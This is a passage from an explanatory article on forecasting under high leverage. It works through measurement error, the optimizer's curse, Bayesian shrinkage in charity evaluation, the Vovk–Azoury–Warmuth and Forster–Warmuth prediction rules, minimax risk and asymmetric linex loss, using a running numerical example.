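where σₓ is the standard deviation of the measurement error and σ_range that of the true inputs. If the error is a tenth as large as the spread of the true inputs, the slope is 1% too shallow, and if they are equal it is half the true slope. Collecting more data does not help, because the factor doesn't depend on the number of cases. Errors in the outcomes have no such effect.

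Ting writes about astronomers who infer the properties of stars from their spectra. Their predictions are too low for high true values and too high for low ones, which Ting calls a bias. For forecasting, however, the flatter line is right, because the forecaster doesn't know the true input and has to predict from the reading. If the true inputs and the errors are both normal, the average outcome among cases with a given reading lies on that line. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) says that errors in the input change the question being answered. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) shows that treating the readings as exact gives the wrong coefficients but still gives valid prediction intervals. So in this case the forecast at a reading of 10 stays at 10.3.

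Now suppose the five old inputs were exact and only the new reading has an error, with variance 1. If new cases come from the same population as the old ones, with mean 3 and variance 2, a reading of 10 is probably too high. The expected true input is 3 + 7 × 2/3 = 7.67, which gives a forecast of 8.2. This time uncertainty changes the forecast through a prior for the input. A forecaster who had no idea where new inputs come from would still forecast 10.3.

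The third possibility is that the old inputs contain errors and the new one is exact. If error made up a quarter of the variance in the recorded inputs, the fitted slope of 0.9 would be about three quarters of the true slope. The forecaster should then use a slope of 1.2, which gives a forecast of 12.4.

### Picking the best-looking estimate

People often make several forecasts and act on the highest one, which gives them another reason to shrink. Suppose the true slope is zero and a forecaster uses least squares on data like the five points to decide whether x = −4 or x = 10 will give the higher outcome. The fitted line will tilt one way or the other by chance, and the forecaster will pick the higher end. On average, the forecast there is 1.4 above the true value. If the choice were between x = 2 and x = 4, the average excess would be only 0.2, because leverage is low there and the forecast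 errors are small.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. Even if each estimate is right on average, the largest of several is too high on average, because an estimate is more likely to be the largest if its error is positive. In their simulation, a decision maker chooses among three options, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. If the three options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If the true values are one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen option still falls short by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

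In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 recent papers in *Management Science* that used data to improve decisions. All but two evaluated the benefits with a method open to this kind of optimism.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the optimizer's curse affects only the stated value of the chosen option, because shrinking every estimate by the same factor towards the same prior mean leaves their order unchanged. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the optimizer is expecting too much from its decisions, not making bad ones.

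That is no longer true when the estimates differ in reliability. Suppose one option has an estimated value of 10 with an error variance of 9, and another has an estimated value of 6 with an error variance of 1. The forecaster's prior for each true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 4.

| estimate | error variance | weight on the estimate | posterior mean | posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
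| 10 | 9 | 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

The option with the lower but more reliable estimate now has the higher expected value, by 1.7, and the probability that the other option is better is about 18%. The forecaster therefore prefers the more reliable option even without any dislike of risk.

Smith and Winkler recommend this adjustment, and Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* brought it to a wider audience. It works because the posterior mean is the expected true value given all the estimates. Choosing the option with the largest posterior mean uses no information beyond those estimates, so there is no reason to expect its true value to fall short of that mean. This holds only if the prior describes the options reasonably well. A flat prior produces no shrinkage, so it does not protect against the optimizer's curse.

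### The charity debate and the choice of prior

The same question came up in charity evaluation, where some donors ranked charities by rough calculations of how much good a donation does and treated the results as expected values. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, objected that this gives no advantage to a well-grounded estimate over a wild guess.

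One of the essay's examples compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The essay cites a formula from the beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate that in effect adds ten reviews, each equal to the site's average, to a beer's own reviews before taking the mean. With the site's average of 3.66, the formula would give the restaurants 4.0 and 4.7. The average of a beer's own v reviews gets a weight of v/(v + 10), so the ten added reviews correspond to λ in ridge regression.

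Karnofsky proposes the same weighting by inverse variance for charities as in the running example, and concludes that a larger claim can justify a smaller estimate. Let the prior for the value of an action have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone claims that an action has a value of X, on evidence so poor that the claim's error also has a standard deviation of X. The posterior mean is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.5, a claim of 10 gives about 0.1, and a claim of 100 gives about 0.01. Karnofsky sees this as the answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for a few dollars and threatens an unimaginably large harm if refused.

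A more extravagant claim implies a lower expected true value when the error grows in proportion to the claim and the prior stays fixed. If the error's standard deviation were always 1, a claim of X would imply an expected value of X/2, so larger claims would always imply larger values. A straight line is the intermediate case. The error variance and the prior variance both grow with the square of the distance, so the expected value stays at 0.61 times the claim.

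Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) treats this as regression to the mean, without an explicit prior. If two quantities are correlated but not perfectly, the most extreme case on one is rarely the most extreme on the other. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the very best, because other skills matter too. Similarly, the charity with the highest estimate is probably not the best charity. Lewis still thinks it is the best bet, since nobody knows which of the others is better. That holds when the estimates are equally reliable, but not for the pair of 10 and 6 above.

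Lewis also calculates the size of the effect, but the calculation needs a correction. Lewis multiplies by the square of the correlation, so at R² = 0.5 an estimate four standard deviations above average gives an expected true value two standard deviations above average. When the estimate and the true value are each measured in their own standard deviations, the right multiplier is the correlation itself, 0.71, and the expected true value is 2.8 standard deviations above average. The squared correlation is the right multiplier when both are in the same units, such as lives saved.

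The harder dispute is about where the prior comes from. BeerAdvocate knows the average rating of all its beers, but Karnofsky points out that nobody has an equivalent figure for charities. It isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. In a comment on the essay, David Barry showed how much the choice of prior matters. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved, assumed that it described a program among the best 5%, and asked what a typical charity would then cost per life. The answer is about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

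The reversal between the options with estimates of 10 and 6 is just as sensitive to the prior. The option with the estimate of 10 stays ahead if the prior variance is above 11 instead of 4, or if the variance is 4 but the prior mean is above 3.5. Coverage Critic (2019) criticises the Bayesian remedy for this sensitivity, arguing that where no particular prior is easy to defend, the adjustment replaces a hard question about the options with one about the prior that may be no easier.

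The shape of the prior also affects the forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord, another commenter, agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior but thought a normal distribution wrong for cases like the mugging. Under a normal prior, values at least seven standard deviations above the mean have a probability of about one in 780 billion, so even good evidence for such a value carries little weight. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and a careful study with error variance 1 gives an estimate of 10, the posterior mean is 5. If there is also a 1% chance that the option belongs to a much more variable group, with variance 100, the posterior mean becomes 9.9, because an estimate of 10 is so improbable for the narrow group that the posterior puts almost all its weight on the wide one.

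But if the estimate of 10 came from a poor study with an error variance of 100, the posterior mean would be 0.10 under the normal prior and 0.14 under the mixed one. A prior that allows for rare large values therefore shrinks a large estimate only slightly when it is precise, but heavily when it is imprecise. In the running example, a forecaster with such a prior for the slope would shrink the estimate of 0.9 by less than the 39% that the normal prior requires, because 0.9 fits the narrow prior poorly.

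Karnofsky responds to these difficulties by giving up on formulas in most cases and relying partly on intuition, which can draw on more experience than anyone can write down. Karnofsky admits that intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Ord replied that the essay mixes two questions: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate expected values. Shrinkage addresses only the second.

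Noah Haber, one of the winners of a contest for criticisms of GiveWell's work, argued that GiveWell should simulate the uncertainty in each cost-effectiveness estimate and rank programs by a low percentile, such as the 20th. GiveWell declined in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) because it already adjusts the inputs of its models for uncertainty before combining them. For example, it multiplies a trial's estimate of the effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 0.13 because nobody has replicated the result and it looks implausibly large, but it accepts the evidence on seasonal malaria prevention almost unchanged. Penalizing deworming again for its uncertainty would take the estimate below what GiveWell's staff believe.

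The percentile rule can select the option with the lower posterior mean. If the higher estimate in the pair above were 17 instead of 10, with its error variance still 9, its posterior mean would be 5.2, compared with 4.8 for the other option. But its 20th percentile would be 3.8, compared with 4.0, so the percentile rule would select the other option, even though its posterior mean is 0.4 lower.

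GiveWell's defence works only where its staff have made the adjustments, and GiveWell found cases where they had not. For insecticide-treated bed nets, it had used each country's noisy tests of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide without adjusting them. As a result, it cut the estimated effect of the nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It planned to shrink such inputs to its model towards a common value. It also acknowledged that it can't check whether adjustments like the one for deworming bring its estimates closer to the truth, since nobody observes the true effects.

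## Rules that shrink forecasts at high leverage

A forecaster can shrink forecasts at high leverage without a prior on the slope. Researchers in machine learning have developed rules that keep squared loss but divide each forecast by a function of its leverage. Most of these rules assume a limit on how large outcomes can be.

The rules pull forecasts towards zero, so their effect depends on where zero is. If we measure the five points' inputs from their average, 3, and outcomes from their average, 4, the least-squares line is 0.9 times the input, with no intercept. At x = 10, the input is then 7 and the forecast is 6.3, measured from the average outcome. The leverage is 7²/10 = 4.9, without the 0.2 that the intercept contributed to the earlier 5.1.

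### An invented observation of zero

The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth (VAW) forecaster adds one made-up case to the data before fitting. For a forecast at x = 10, that case has x = 10 and an outcome of zero, measured from the average outcome. The forecast is the height at x = 10 of the line fitted to all six points. The made-up case leaves the sum of products at 9 but raises the sum of squared inputs from 10 to 59. The slope therefore falls to 9/59 = 0.153, and the forecast is 1.07 above the average, or 5.07 instead of 10.3.

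The general formula starts from the ridge forecast, x*ᵀA⁻¹b, where A = XᵀX + λI, λ is the ridge penalty and b = Xᵀy. The invented case changes A to A + x*x*ᵀ and leaves b alone, because its outcome is zero. Let q = x*ᵀA⁻¹x*, which is the leverage with the ridge penalty included. Then

(A + x*x*ᵀ)A⁻¹x* = x* + x*q = (1 + q)x*,

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of A + x*x*ᵀ gives

(A + x*x*ᵀ)⁻¹x* = A⁻¹x*/(1 + q).

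The VAW forecast is the ridge forecast divided by 1 + q. This follows from the Sherman–Morrison identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one matrix is added to it. With λ = 0, q is the ordinary leverage, and the VAW forecast is 6.3/5.9 = 1.07. With λ = 1, the ridge forecast is 5.73, q is 4.45, and the VAW forecast is 5.73/5.45 = 1.05.

The new line's height at x = 10 is also a weighted average of the invented outcome, which is zero, and the old forecast. The invented case has a leverage of 4.9/5.9 = 0.83 among the six points, so the weights are 83% and 17% respectively.

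Unlike a normal prior on the slope, the VAW forecaster shrinks the forecast more the further out the input lies, so its forecasts don't form a straight line. For the five points, the forecasts rise to 1.42 above the average at about x = 6.2 and then fall back towards it.

### Forecasting against a hostile sequence

Vovk devised the forecaster in *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression* for a game between a learner and nature. In each round nature picks an input, the learner forecasts, and nature then picks an outcome between −Y and Y, a bound the learner doesn't need to know. Nature can choose freely, and the outcomes need not follow a line or any probability distribution.

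No learner can guarantee a small total loss in such a game, so the usual measure is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best line chosen with hindsight. Vovk compares the learner with a line that also pays a charge of λ times the sum of its squared coefficients. With p coefficients and inputs between −B and B, the learner's total squared loss over T rounds exceeds the line's loss plus this charge by at most

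pY² log(1 + TB²/λ).

For one input, with the input and outcomes between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, the bound is 6.9 after 1,000 rounds. Vovk also proves that no other method can improve on the factor p.

An example from the same paper shows how the invented zero helps. Each input is vastly larger than the one before, and the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1. The ridge line passes almost exactly through the latest case, because that case has by far the largest input, so the line's forecast at the next input is enormous. Cutting that forecast back to the range from −1 to 1 gives the previous outcome, which is always wrong by 2, so the loss is about 4 per round. The VAW forecast is close to zero, so it loses about 1 per round, as does the best line.

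Azoury and Warmuth (2001), in *Relative Loss Bounds for On-Line Density Estimation*, gave a shorter proof of Vovk's bounds. They call their version the Forward Algorithm because it forecasts using a guess about the coming example.

*Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that without a ridge penalty, the VAW forecaster's regret is at most the sum, over all rounds, of the squared outcome times the leverage of that round's input among the inputs so far. On the five points, taken in order from x = 1 to x = 5, the forecaster's total loss is 6.73 and the best line's is 1.90, so the regret is 4.83, and the bound is 5.8.

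Least squares would have lost only 6.11 on the same five rounds, because these outcomes roughly follow a line. The invented zero protects the forecaster against adversarial outcomes, but it increases the loss when they aren't adversarial.

### How far the protection can go

Vovk's bound becomes useless if the inputs or the coefficients can be arbitrarily large. In 2019, Gaillard, Gerchinovitz, Huard and Stoltz asked whether any method could have a regret bound that holds however large they are. Chen and colleagues showed in May 2026 that the answer depends on the number of inputs.

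With a single input variable, such a bound exists and grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The method that achieves it restarts whenever the variable's value is far larger than the earlier ones. Within each stretch, it combines the VAW forecaster with one that always predicts zero and gives most of the initial weight to the latter, so the many stretches that turn out not to matter add almost nothing to the regret.

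With two or more inputs, any such bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds. In the proof, the outcomes are fair coin tosses, 1 or −1, so the learner can't do better than forecast zero and lose 1 per round. But nature picks each new input in a direction in which the line fitted so far forecasts exactly zero, and far enough out to have a high leverage q. The best line in hindsight can then bend towards the new outcome with almost no loss of fit elsewhere. Each round increases that line's expected advantage over the learner by q/(1 + q), which is 0.83 at a leverage of 4.9 and 0.99 at a leverage of 99. The learner's expected regret can therefore come arbitrarily close to 1 per round, which is no better than the guarantee for always forecasting zero. With a single input, no such direction exists unless the fitted slope is zero.

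The obstacle is the size of the coefficients, because the proof still works when all its inputs are scaled down to lie within a fixed range.

Chen and colleagues recover a useful bound by restricting how nature chooses the inputs. They assume that nature draws each input at random, and that no region of inputs is ever more than C times as likely as under some fixed distribution. The regret of the VAW forecaster without a ridge penalty then grows roughly with the square root of pCT, however large the inputs are. The learner doesn't need to know the fixed distribution.

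The method is still used for other prediction problems. For example, Dogariu, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) chose it in *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* because its loss grows only logarithmically with the size of the set of candidate coefficients.

### Dividing by the square

Many forecasters have a fixed data set and one new case to predict. Forster and Warmuth, in *Relative Expected Instantaneous Loss Bounds*, adapted the VAW forecaster to this situation, assuming that the old cases and the new one are independent draws from the same population. Their rule uses no ridge penalty, and multiplies the VAW forecast by one minus the leverage of the invented case. Since that leverage is h*/(1 + h*), the extra factor is 1/(1 + h*), and the forecast is

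least-squares forecast/(1 + h*)².

At x = 10 this gives 6.3/5.9² = 0.18, so the forecast is 4.18, almost the average outcome. If the new input lies in a direction in which the data do not vary, least squares does not give a unique forecast, and the Forster–Warmuth forecast is zero.

Truncation is simpler. A forecaster who knows that outcomes lie between −m and m uses the least-squares forecast, but replaces anything above m with m and anything below −m with −m. If the five outcomes come from a scale of 1 to 7, then m = 3 when outcomes are measured from the midpoint of 4, and the truncated forecast at x = 10 is 7 on the original scale.

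| x* | leverage | least squares | VAW (λ = 0) | Forster–Warmuth | truncated to 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 5.07 | 4.18 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 28.9 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Truncation changes a forecast only when it falls outside the known range, and it requires the forecaster to know m. The VAW and Forster–Warmuth rules shrink forecasts even within the data and don't require knowing m.

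Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *Forster-Warmuth Counterfactual Regression*, describe the extra factor as a control on extrapolation, since it is close to 1 near the observed inputs and close to 0 far from them. They use the rule to estimate curves by regressing on many functions of the input, such as its powers. The Forster–Warmuth rule does this well under weaker restrictions on those functions than ordinary least squares needs. They use it to estimate how the effect of a heart procedure on 30-day survival varies with a patient's chance of survival on admission.

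### Where zero is

The least-squares forecast is 10.3 whichever outcome counts as zero, but the other two forecasts depend on that choice. If the forecaster leaves the outcomes as they are and includes an intercept, the leverage at x = 10 is 5.1. The VAW forecast is then 10.3/6.1 = 1.7 and the Forster–Warmuth forecast is 0.28, both below every outcome in the data. Even at x = 3, in the middle of the data, the VAW forecast is 3.3 and the Forster–Warmuth forecast is 2.8, compared with 4.0 for least squares.

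If the forecaster measures outcomes from 10 instead, the least-squares forecast is only 0.3 above the new zero, and the VAW forecast is 10.05 on the original scale. The choice of zero acts much like a prior mean, and at high leverage the data have little influence on the forecast. The same rule can then give almost any forecast from the same data, depending on where the forecaster sets zero.

The guarantees for these rules assume that the forecaster chooses a zero point before seeing the data. Centring on the sample averages, as in the table, departs slightly from this assumption. A forecaster who had always planned to measure outcomes from 4, and kept an intercept in the model, would get forecasts of 1.03 and 0.17 above the average at x = 10, almost the same as before.

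### A guarantee for any distribution of inputs

The guarantees concern excess risk, which is a rule's expected squared error on a new case from the population minus that of the best line. In *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021) assume only that the average squared outcome at every input is at most m² (E[Y² | X] ≤ m²). This assumption allows occasional extreme outcomes, places no condition on the inputs, and doesn't require the true relation to be linear.

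With n cases and p coefficients, the expected excess risk is then at most 2m²p/n for the Forster–Warmuth rule and at most 8m²p/n for truncated least squares. Forster and Warmuth first proved their bound for bounded outcomes. An earlier bound for truncation, by Györfi, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk, had an extra logarithmic factor and an added term equal to seven times the error from approximating the true relation by a linear function. Mourtada and colleagues removed both.

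The proof for the Forster–Warmuth rule shows why the rule divides by the square. It draws n + 1 cases from the population and treats each in turn as the new one. The rule's expected loss on a new case equals its expected average loss over these n + 1 trials. The least-squares line through all n + 1 cases fits them, on average, at least as well as the best line for the population, so it is enough to compare the rule with the least-squares line, case by case.

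For a case with outcome y, let ℓ be its leverage among the n + 1 cases and let z be the VAW forecast from the others. The least-squares line through all the cases has height z + ℓy at this input, and the Forster–Warmuth forecast is (1 − ℓ)z. The difference between the two squared errors is

[(1 − ℓ)z − y]² − [z + ℓy − y]² = ℓ(2 − ℓ)(y² − z²).

Both squares contain the term −2(1 − ℓ)zy, so it cancels. The remainder is at most 2ℓy² for any z. The leverages add up to at most p, so the remainder averages at most 2m²p/(n + 1) over the n + 1 cases. Without the extra factor 1 − ℓ, a term in zy would remain. Forster and Warmuth say they chose the factor to remove such terms and could not prove a bound of this kind for the VAW forecaster or for least squares. They leave open whether the factor improves forecasts on real data.

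They also show that no rule can do much better in the worst case. For large samples, every rule has some population with bounded outcomes for which its excess risk is about m²p/n, half the Forster–Warmuth bound.

The bounds are loose with only a few cases. For five cases, one coefficient and m = 3, the Forster–Warmuth bound is 3.6 and the truncation bound, in its slightly sharper form with n + 1 in the denominator, is 12. Always forecasting zero has an excess risk of at most m² = 9, so the truncation bound is uninformative here. With 100 cases, the bounds fall to 0.18 and 0.71.

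### Why every line can fail

No method that chooses a linear function can have a guarantee like this. Mourtada and colleagues take this result from a theorem by Ohad Shamir. Even with a single input, for any such method there is a population with outcomes between −m and m in which its expected excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of m².

For example, every case in a uniform population might have input 1 and outcome 1, while in a mixed population 99% of cases are like that and 1% have input 100 and outcome 0. A sample of 100 cases from the mixed population has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare cases, in which case it is identical to a sample of the same size from the uniform population.

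After seeing 100 ordinary cases, the forecaster has to pick one slope. A slope of 1 is perfect in the uniform population, but in the mixed population it forecasts 100 for the rare cases, where the outcome is 0, giving an excess risk of 99. A slope of 0 is almost ideal in the mixed population but has an excess risk of 1 in the uniform one. The best compromise is a slope of about 0.15, and even that cannot guarantee an expected excess risk below 0.72 in both populations.

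The Forster–Warmuth rule avoids the dilemma because its forecasts need not lie on a line. After 100 ordinary cases, the leverage is 0.01 at input 1 and 100 at input 100. The rule forecasts 0.98 at input 1 and 0.01 at input 100. These forecasts are nearly right in both populations. The rule's guarantee for 100 cases is 0.02.

Limiting the size of the coefficients helps only partly. Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors*, study least squares with bounded inputs and outcomes and a cap on the length of the coefficient vector. They construct a population in which the capped fit has excess risk of order p^1.5/n, while the Forster–Warmuth rule achieves order p/n. Most inputs are of one kind, but rare ones with high leverage force least squares to overfit a small part of the sample. The construction refutes Shamir's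 conjecture that capped least squares was as good as any method of choosing a line could be under these conditions.

### Good on average, bad in some samples

A bound on expected excess risk averages over the samples a forecaster might have drawn, so it can hold even if some samples lead to a large excess risk. Mourtada and colleagues show that both truncated least squares and the Forster–Warmuth rule can have an excess risk that is a fixed fraction of m², with a probability that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

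In their example, the input is 1 and the outcome is m, except that with probability 1/n the input is √n and the outcome is 0. Take n = 100 and m = 1, so the rare input is 10. The best line has a slope of about 0.5 and a risk of 0.50. A sample of 100 usually contains about one rare case, but 2% of samples contain four or more. In those samples the fitted slope is at most 0.2, and so is each rule's forecast at input 1, where the outcome is 1. Each rule's risk is then at least 0.63, well above the best line's 0.50.

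The average stays low because 37% of the samples contain no rare cases. In those samples, truncated least squares has a risk of 0.01 and the Forster–Warmuth rule a risk of 0.06, both far lower than any line's. Their excess risk there is negative, which is impossible for a method that chooses a line. This offsets the positive excess risk in other samples.

Mourtada and colleagues construct a more complicated rule that avoids this by combining truncation with median-of-means, which splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the block averages so that a few extreme cases cannot dominate. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk is at most a constant times m²[p log(n/p) + log(1/δ)]/n. They also prove that the condition on outcomes is necessary, because no rule has a useful guarantee for every distribution of inputs if the average squared outcome can grow without limit as the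 input varies.

### Least squares is minimax when the line is true

If the true relation is a line, the unadjusted least-squares forecast is exactly minimax, meaning that no other rule has a smaller worst-case expected loss. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2020) shows this for every distribution of inputs that gives least squares a unique answer. The worst case is taken over all values of the true coefficients and all noise with mean zero and variance at most σ² at every input. Even a rule that uses σ² or the distribution of the inputs can't do better in the worst case.

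The worst-case excess risk is σ² times the average leverage of a new case. In terms of the new case's leverage ℓ among all n + 1 cases, it is

σ² × average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ).

The average of ℓ is p/(n + 1) whatever the inputs are, but ℓ/(1 − ℓ) rises faster and faster as ℓ grows, so uneven leverage makes forecasting harder. If ℓ is always 0.2, the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is 0.25. If ℓ is 0 half the time and 0.4 the other half, it is 0.33. The risk is therefore at least σ²p/(n − p + 1). For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, the risk is σ²p/(n − p − 1), which is almost as low.

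With σ² = 0.633, five cases and one coefficient, the lower limit is 0.13 and the risk for normal inputs is 0.21. The Forster–Warmuth bound for five cases was higher, at 3.6, because it depends on the size of the outcomes as well as the noise. This dependence is unavoidable without further assumptions, and Mourtada and colleagues show that it remains even when there is no noise.

The proof that no rule beats least squares in worst-case risk uses normal priors on the coefficients. Under such a prior, the ridge forecast has the lowest average risk, which can't exceed the worst-case risk of any rule. As the prior widens, the ridge forecast approaches least squares, and its average risk approaches the least-squares risk. The flat prior that gave 10.3 is the limit of these widening priors.

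For some distributions of inputs, the worst-case risk is infinite. If the five inputs in the running example were random draws from the numbers 1 to 5, there would be one chance in 625 that all five were equal. The data would then contain no information about the slope, and unless the slope were limited, the error could be arbitrarily large. Mourtada notes that some knowledge about the true coefficients is then essential. Even when the worst-case risk is finite, such knowledge can make another rule better than least squares.

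### What a bound on outcomes adds

Least squares is minimax when the true relationship is linear and the slope can be any size. The Forster–Warmuth rule's guarantee requires bounded outcomes but holds even if the relationship isn't linear. These assumptions lead to very different forecasts at x = 10.

For a forecaster who accepts the linear model and the flat prior, forecasting 5.07 instead of the predictive mean of 10.3 would add 27.4 to the expected loss, and forecasting 4.18 would add 37.4. If the linear model is true, the VAW forecast at x = 10 has a lower expected error than least squares only when the true slope is between −0.30 and 0.30, and the Forster–Warmuth forecast only when it is between −0.26 and 0.26. Given the five data points, slopes this shallow are very unlikely.

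A limit on outcomes is information that the flat-prior model doesn't contain. Suppose the forecaster knows that the expected outcome can't be above 7 at any input up to 10. Then a line with a slope of 0.9 can't continue to x = 10. Either the slope is much lower than the five points suggest, or the relation bends. A forecaster who still believes in a line, and otherwise keeps the flat prior, should discard every line that is above 7 or below 1 at x = 10. The remaining lines have a mean height there of about 6.3 on the original scale, which replaces the forecast of 10.3. The new forecast is still a predictive mean, but under the restricted prior. Truncating the original forecast to 7 uses the same knowledge more crudely.

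The other rules shrink the forecast further, to 5.07 and 4.18, because they are designed for the worst case rather than for an average over plausible cases. If a forecaster knows only that an outcome lies between −m and m, a forecast of zero has a squared error of at most m², while a forecast of m can have a squared error of 4m². At very high leverage the data put almost no constraint on the worst case, so a forecast near zero is the safe choice.

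Forster and Warmuth also solve a case with no inputs, where this difference between the criteria is easy to see. The task is to forecast the next outcome from n earlier ones, all between −1 and 1. Their rule divides the average of the earlier outcomes by 1 + 1/√n, and no rule has a lower worst-case excess risk. With 100 outcomes the divisor is 1.1 and the worst-case excess risk is 0.0083, compared with 0.01 for the plain average. But if every outcome is either 1 or −1 and their true mean is 0.9, the plain average has an excess risk of 0.0019, while the shrunken average still has 0.0083. Someone who thought a mean of 0.9 was about as likely as any other would not choose the shrunken average for its small advantage near zero.

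The guarantees are also averages over new inputs from the same population as the data, so a rule can forecast poorly at high leverage and still satisfy them if such inputs are rare, as they must be. Because ℓ averages at most p/(n + 1), an input with a leverage of 4.9 or more (ℓ of at least 0.83) can occur at most 20% of the time with five cases and one coefficient, and at most 2.4% of the time with 50 cases. Yang and colleagues say this is why bias far from the data does little harm to the average error. The reasoning doesn't apply to a forecaster who has chosen x = 10 in advance, or who has to forecast there repeatedly. For that forecaster, the case for 4.18 depends on believing that outcomes at x = 10 are probably close to the average, which the guarantees don't show.

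## Other loss functions and transformed outcomes

Leverage can change the best forecast even when outcomes are unbounded and the prior is flat. Under a loss other than squared error, the best forecast may be a quantile or another feature of the predictive distribution instead of its mean. If the regression predicts the logarithm of an outcome, or the odds of an event, the mean of the outcome itself depends on the variance. The examples below keep the flat prior and, unless otherwise noted, a known noise variance of 0.633.

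### When a forecast that is too high costs more

A seller's agent who values a house too high may leave the owner with a house that nobody buys, while one who values it too low loses the owner some money. In 1975 Hal Varian, writing about real estate assessment, proposed a loss for such cases. It is called linex because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. For a forecast f and an outcome y, the loss is

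b[exp(a(f − y)) − a(f − y) − 1].

The constant b only sets the units. If a is positive, a forecast that is too high has a larger loss than one that is too low by the same amount. With a = 1 and b = 1, the loss is 4.4 for a forecast that is 2 too high and 1.1 for one that is 2 too low. If a is close to zero, the loss is almost proportional to squared loss.

To find the best forecast, we need the average of exp(−ay) over the predictive distribution. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance V it is exp(−am + a²V/2), so the expected loss is

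b[exp(a(f − m) + a²V/2) − a(f − m) − 1].

The derivative with respect to f is zero when the exponential equals 1, which gives

f = m − aV/2.

*Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) applies this result to regression, where V = σ²(1 + h*). With a = 1, the forecast falls from 4.0 to 3.6 at x = 3 and from 10.3 to 8.4 at x = 10. With a = −1, which penalizes low forecasts more heavily, the forecast at x = 10 rises to 12.2.

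The best forecasts no longer lie on the regression line. The adjustment grows with the square of the distance from the data, while the line rises only in proportion to the distance, so the forecasts eventually fall. With a = 1, they peak at 10.0 near x = 17.

The adjustment doesn't depend on the flat prior. Over repeated samples from any true line, the least-squares forecast error is normal with mean zero and variance σ²(1 + h*), so the same calculation applies. At x = 10 the expected loss is 5.9 for the least-squares forecast and 1.9 for the adjusted one, whatever the true coefficients are. Least squares is therefore inadmissible under linex loss, meaning that another rule is never worse and sometimes better. Zellner adds that least squares remains inadmissible when the forecaster estimates σ². With the running example's three degrees of freedom, the adjusted forecast then has an expected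 loss of 2.9.

Zellner wanted to defend forecasters against a charge of irrationality. Economists had treated forecasts that were wrong on average in one direction as evidence that the forecasters were not using their information well. But someone who minimizes linex loss with a = 1 will deliberately forecast too low, by 1.9 on average at x = 10. Zellner notes that professional forecasters in one survey mostly underestimated inflation and overestimated economic growth, which would fit a positive a for inflation and a negative a for growth. He concedes that past errors alone cannot show whether this is the explanation. However, the formula implies that a deliberate bias of this kind should be five times as large at x = 10 as at x = 3, so errors that don't follow this pattern could count against the explanation.

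Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, prove more generally that if the predictive distribution is normal and the loss depends only on the forecast error, the best forecast is the mean plus an adjustment that depends only on the loss function and the predictive variance. With financial data in mind, where the variance changes over time, they warn against using one adjustment based on the average variance, which can do worse than no adjustment when the variance is low. The same can happen in regression when the variance changes with leverage. Lowering every forecast by 1.9, the best adjustment at x = 10, gives an expected loss of 1.14 at x = 3, compared with 0.46 for no adjustment and 0.38 for the best adjustment at that point.

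Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, applied asymmetric loss to data on 133 house sales, with nine explanatory variables. They asked a real estate agent how costly various errors would be and fitted three loss functions to the answers. In the simplest, each dollar of overvaluation cost about 1.5 times as much as a dollar of undervaluation. They then valued two houses, one close to the average and one smaller and newer, with no garage or fireplace. With a flat prior, the predictive variances they report imply leverages of about 0.02 for the first house and 0.31 for the second.

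| | typical house | unusual house |
|---|---|---|
| predictive mean | $110,074 | $83,829 |
| linex adjustment | −$795 | −$1,021 |
| asymmetric linear adjustment | −$2,105 | −$2,385 |

The adjustment is larger for the unusual house in every case, but leverage accounts for little of it because, with 133 sales, most of the variance comes from noise. Ignoring the adjustments would raise the agent's expected loss by only 1% to 3%, depending on the loss function. With a prior based on the agent's beliefs, the linex adjustments were −$740 and −$808. They are closer together because the prior reduces the variance most where leverage is high.

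### Ordering stock

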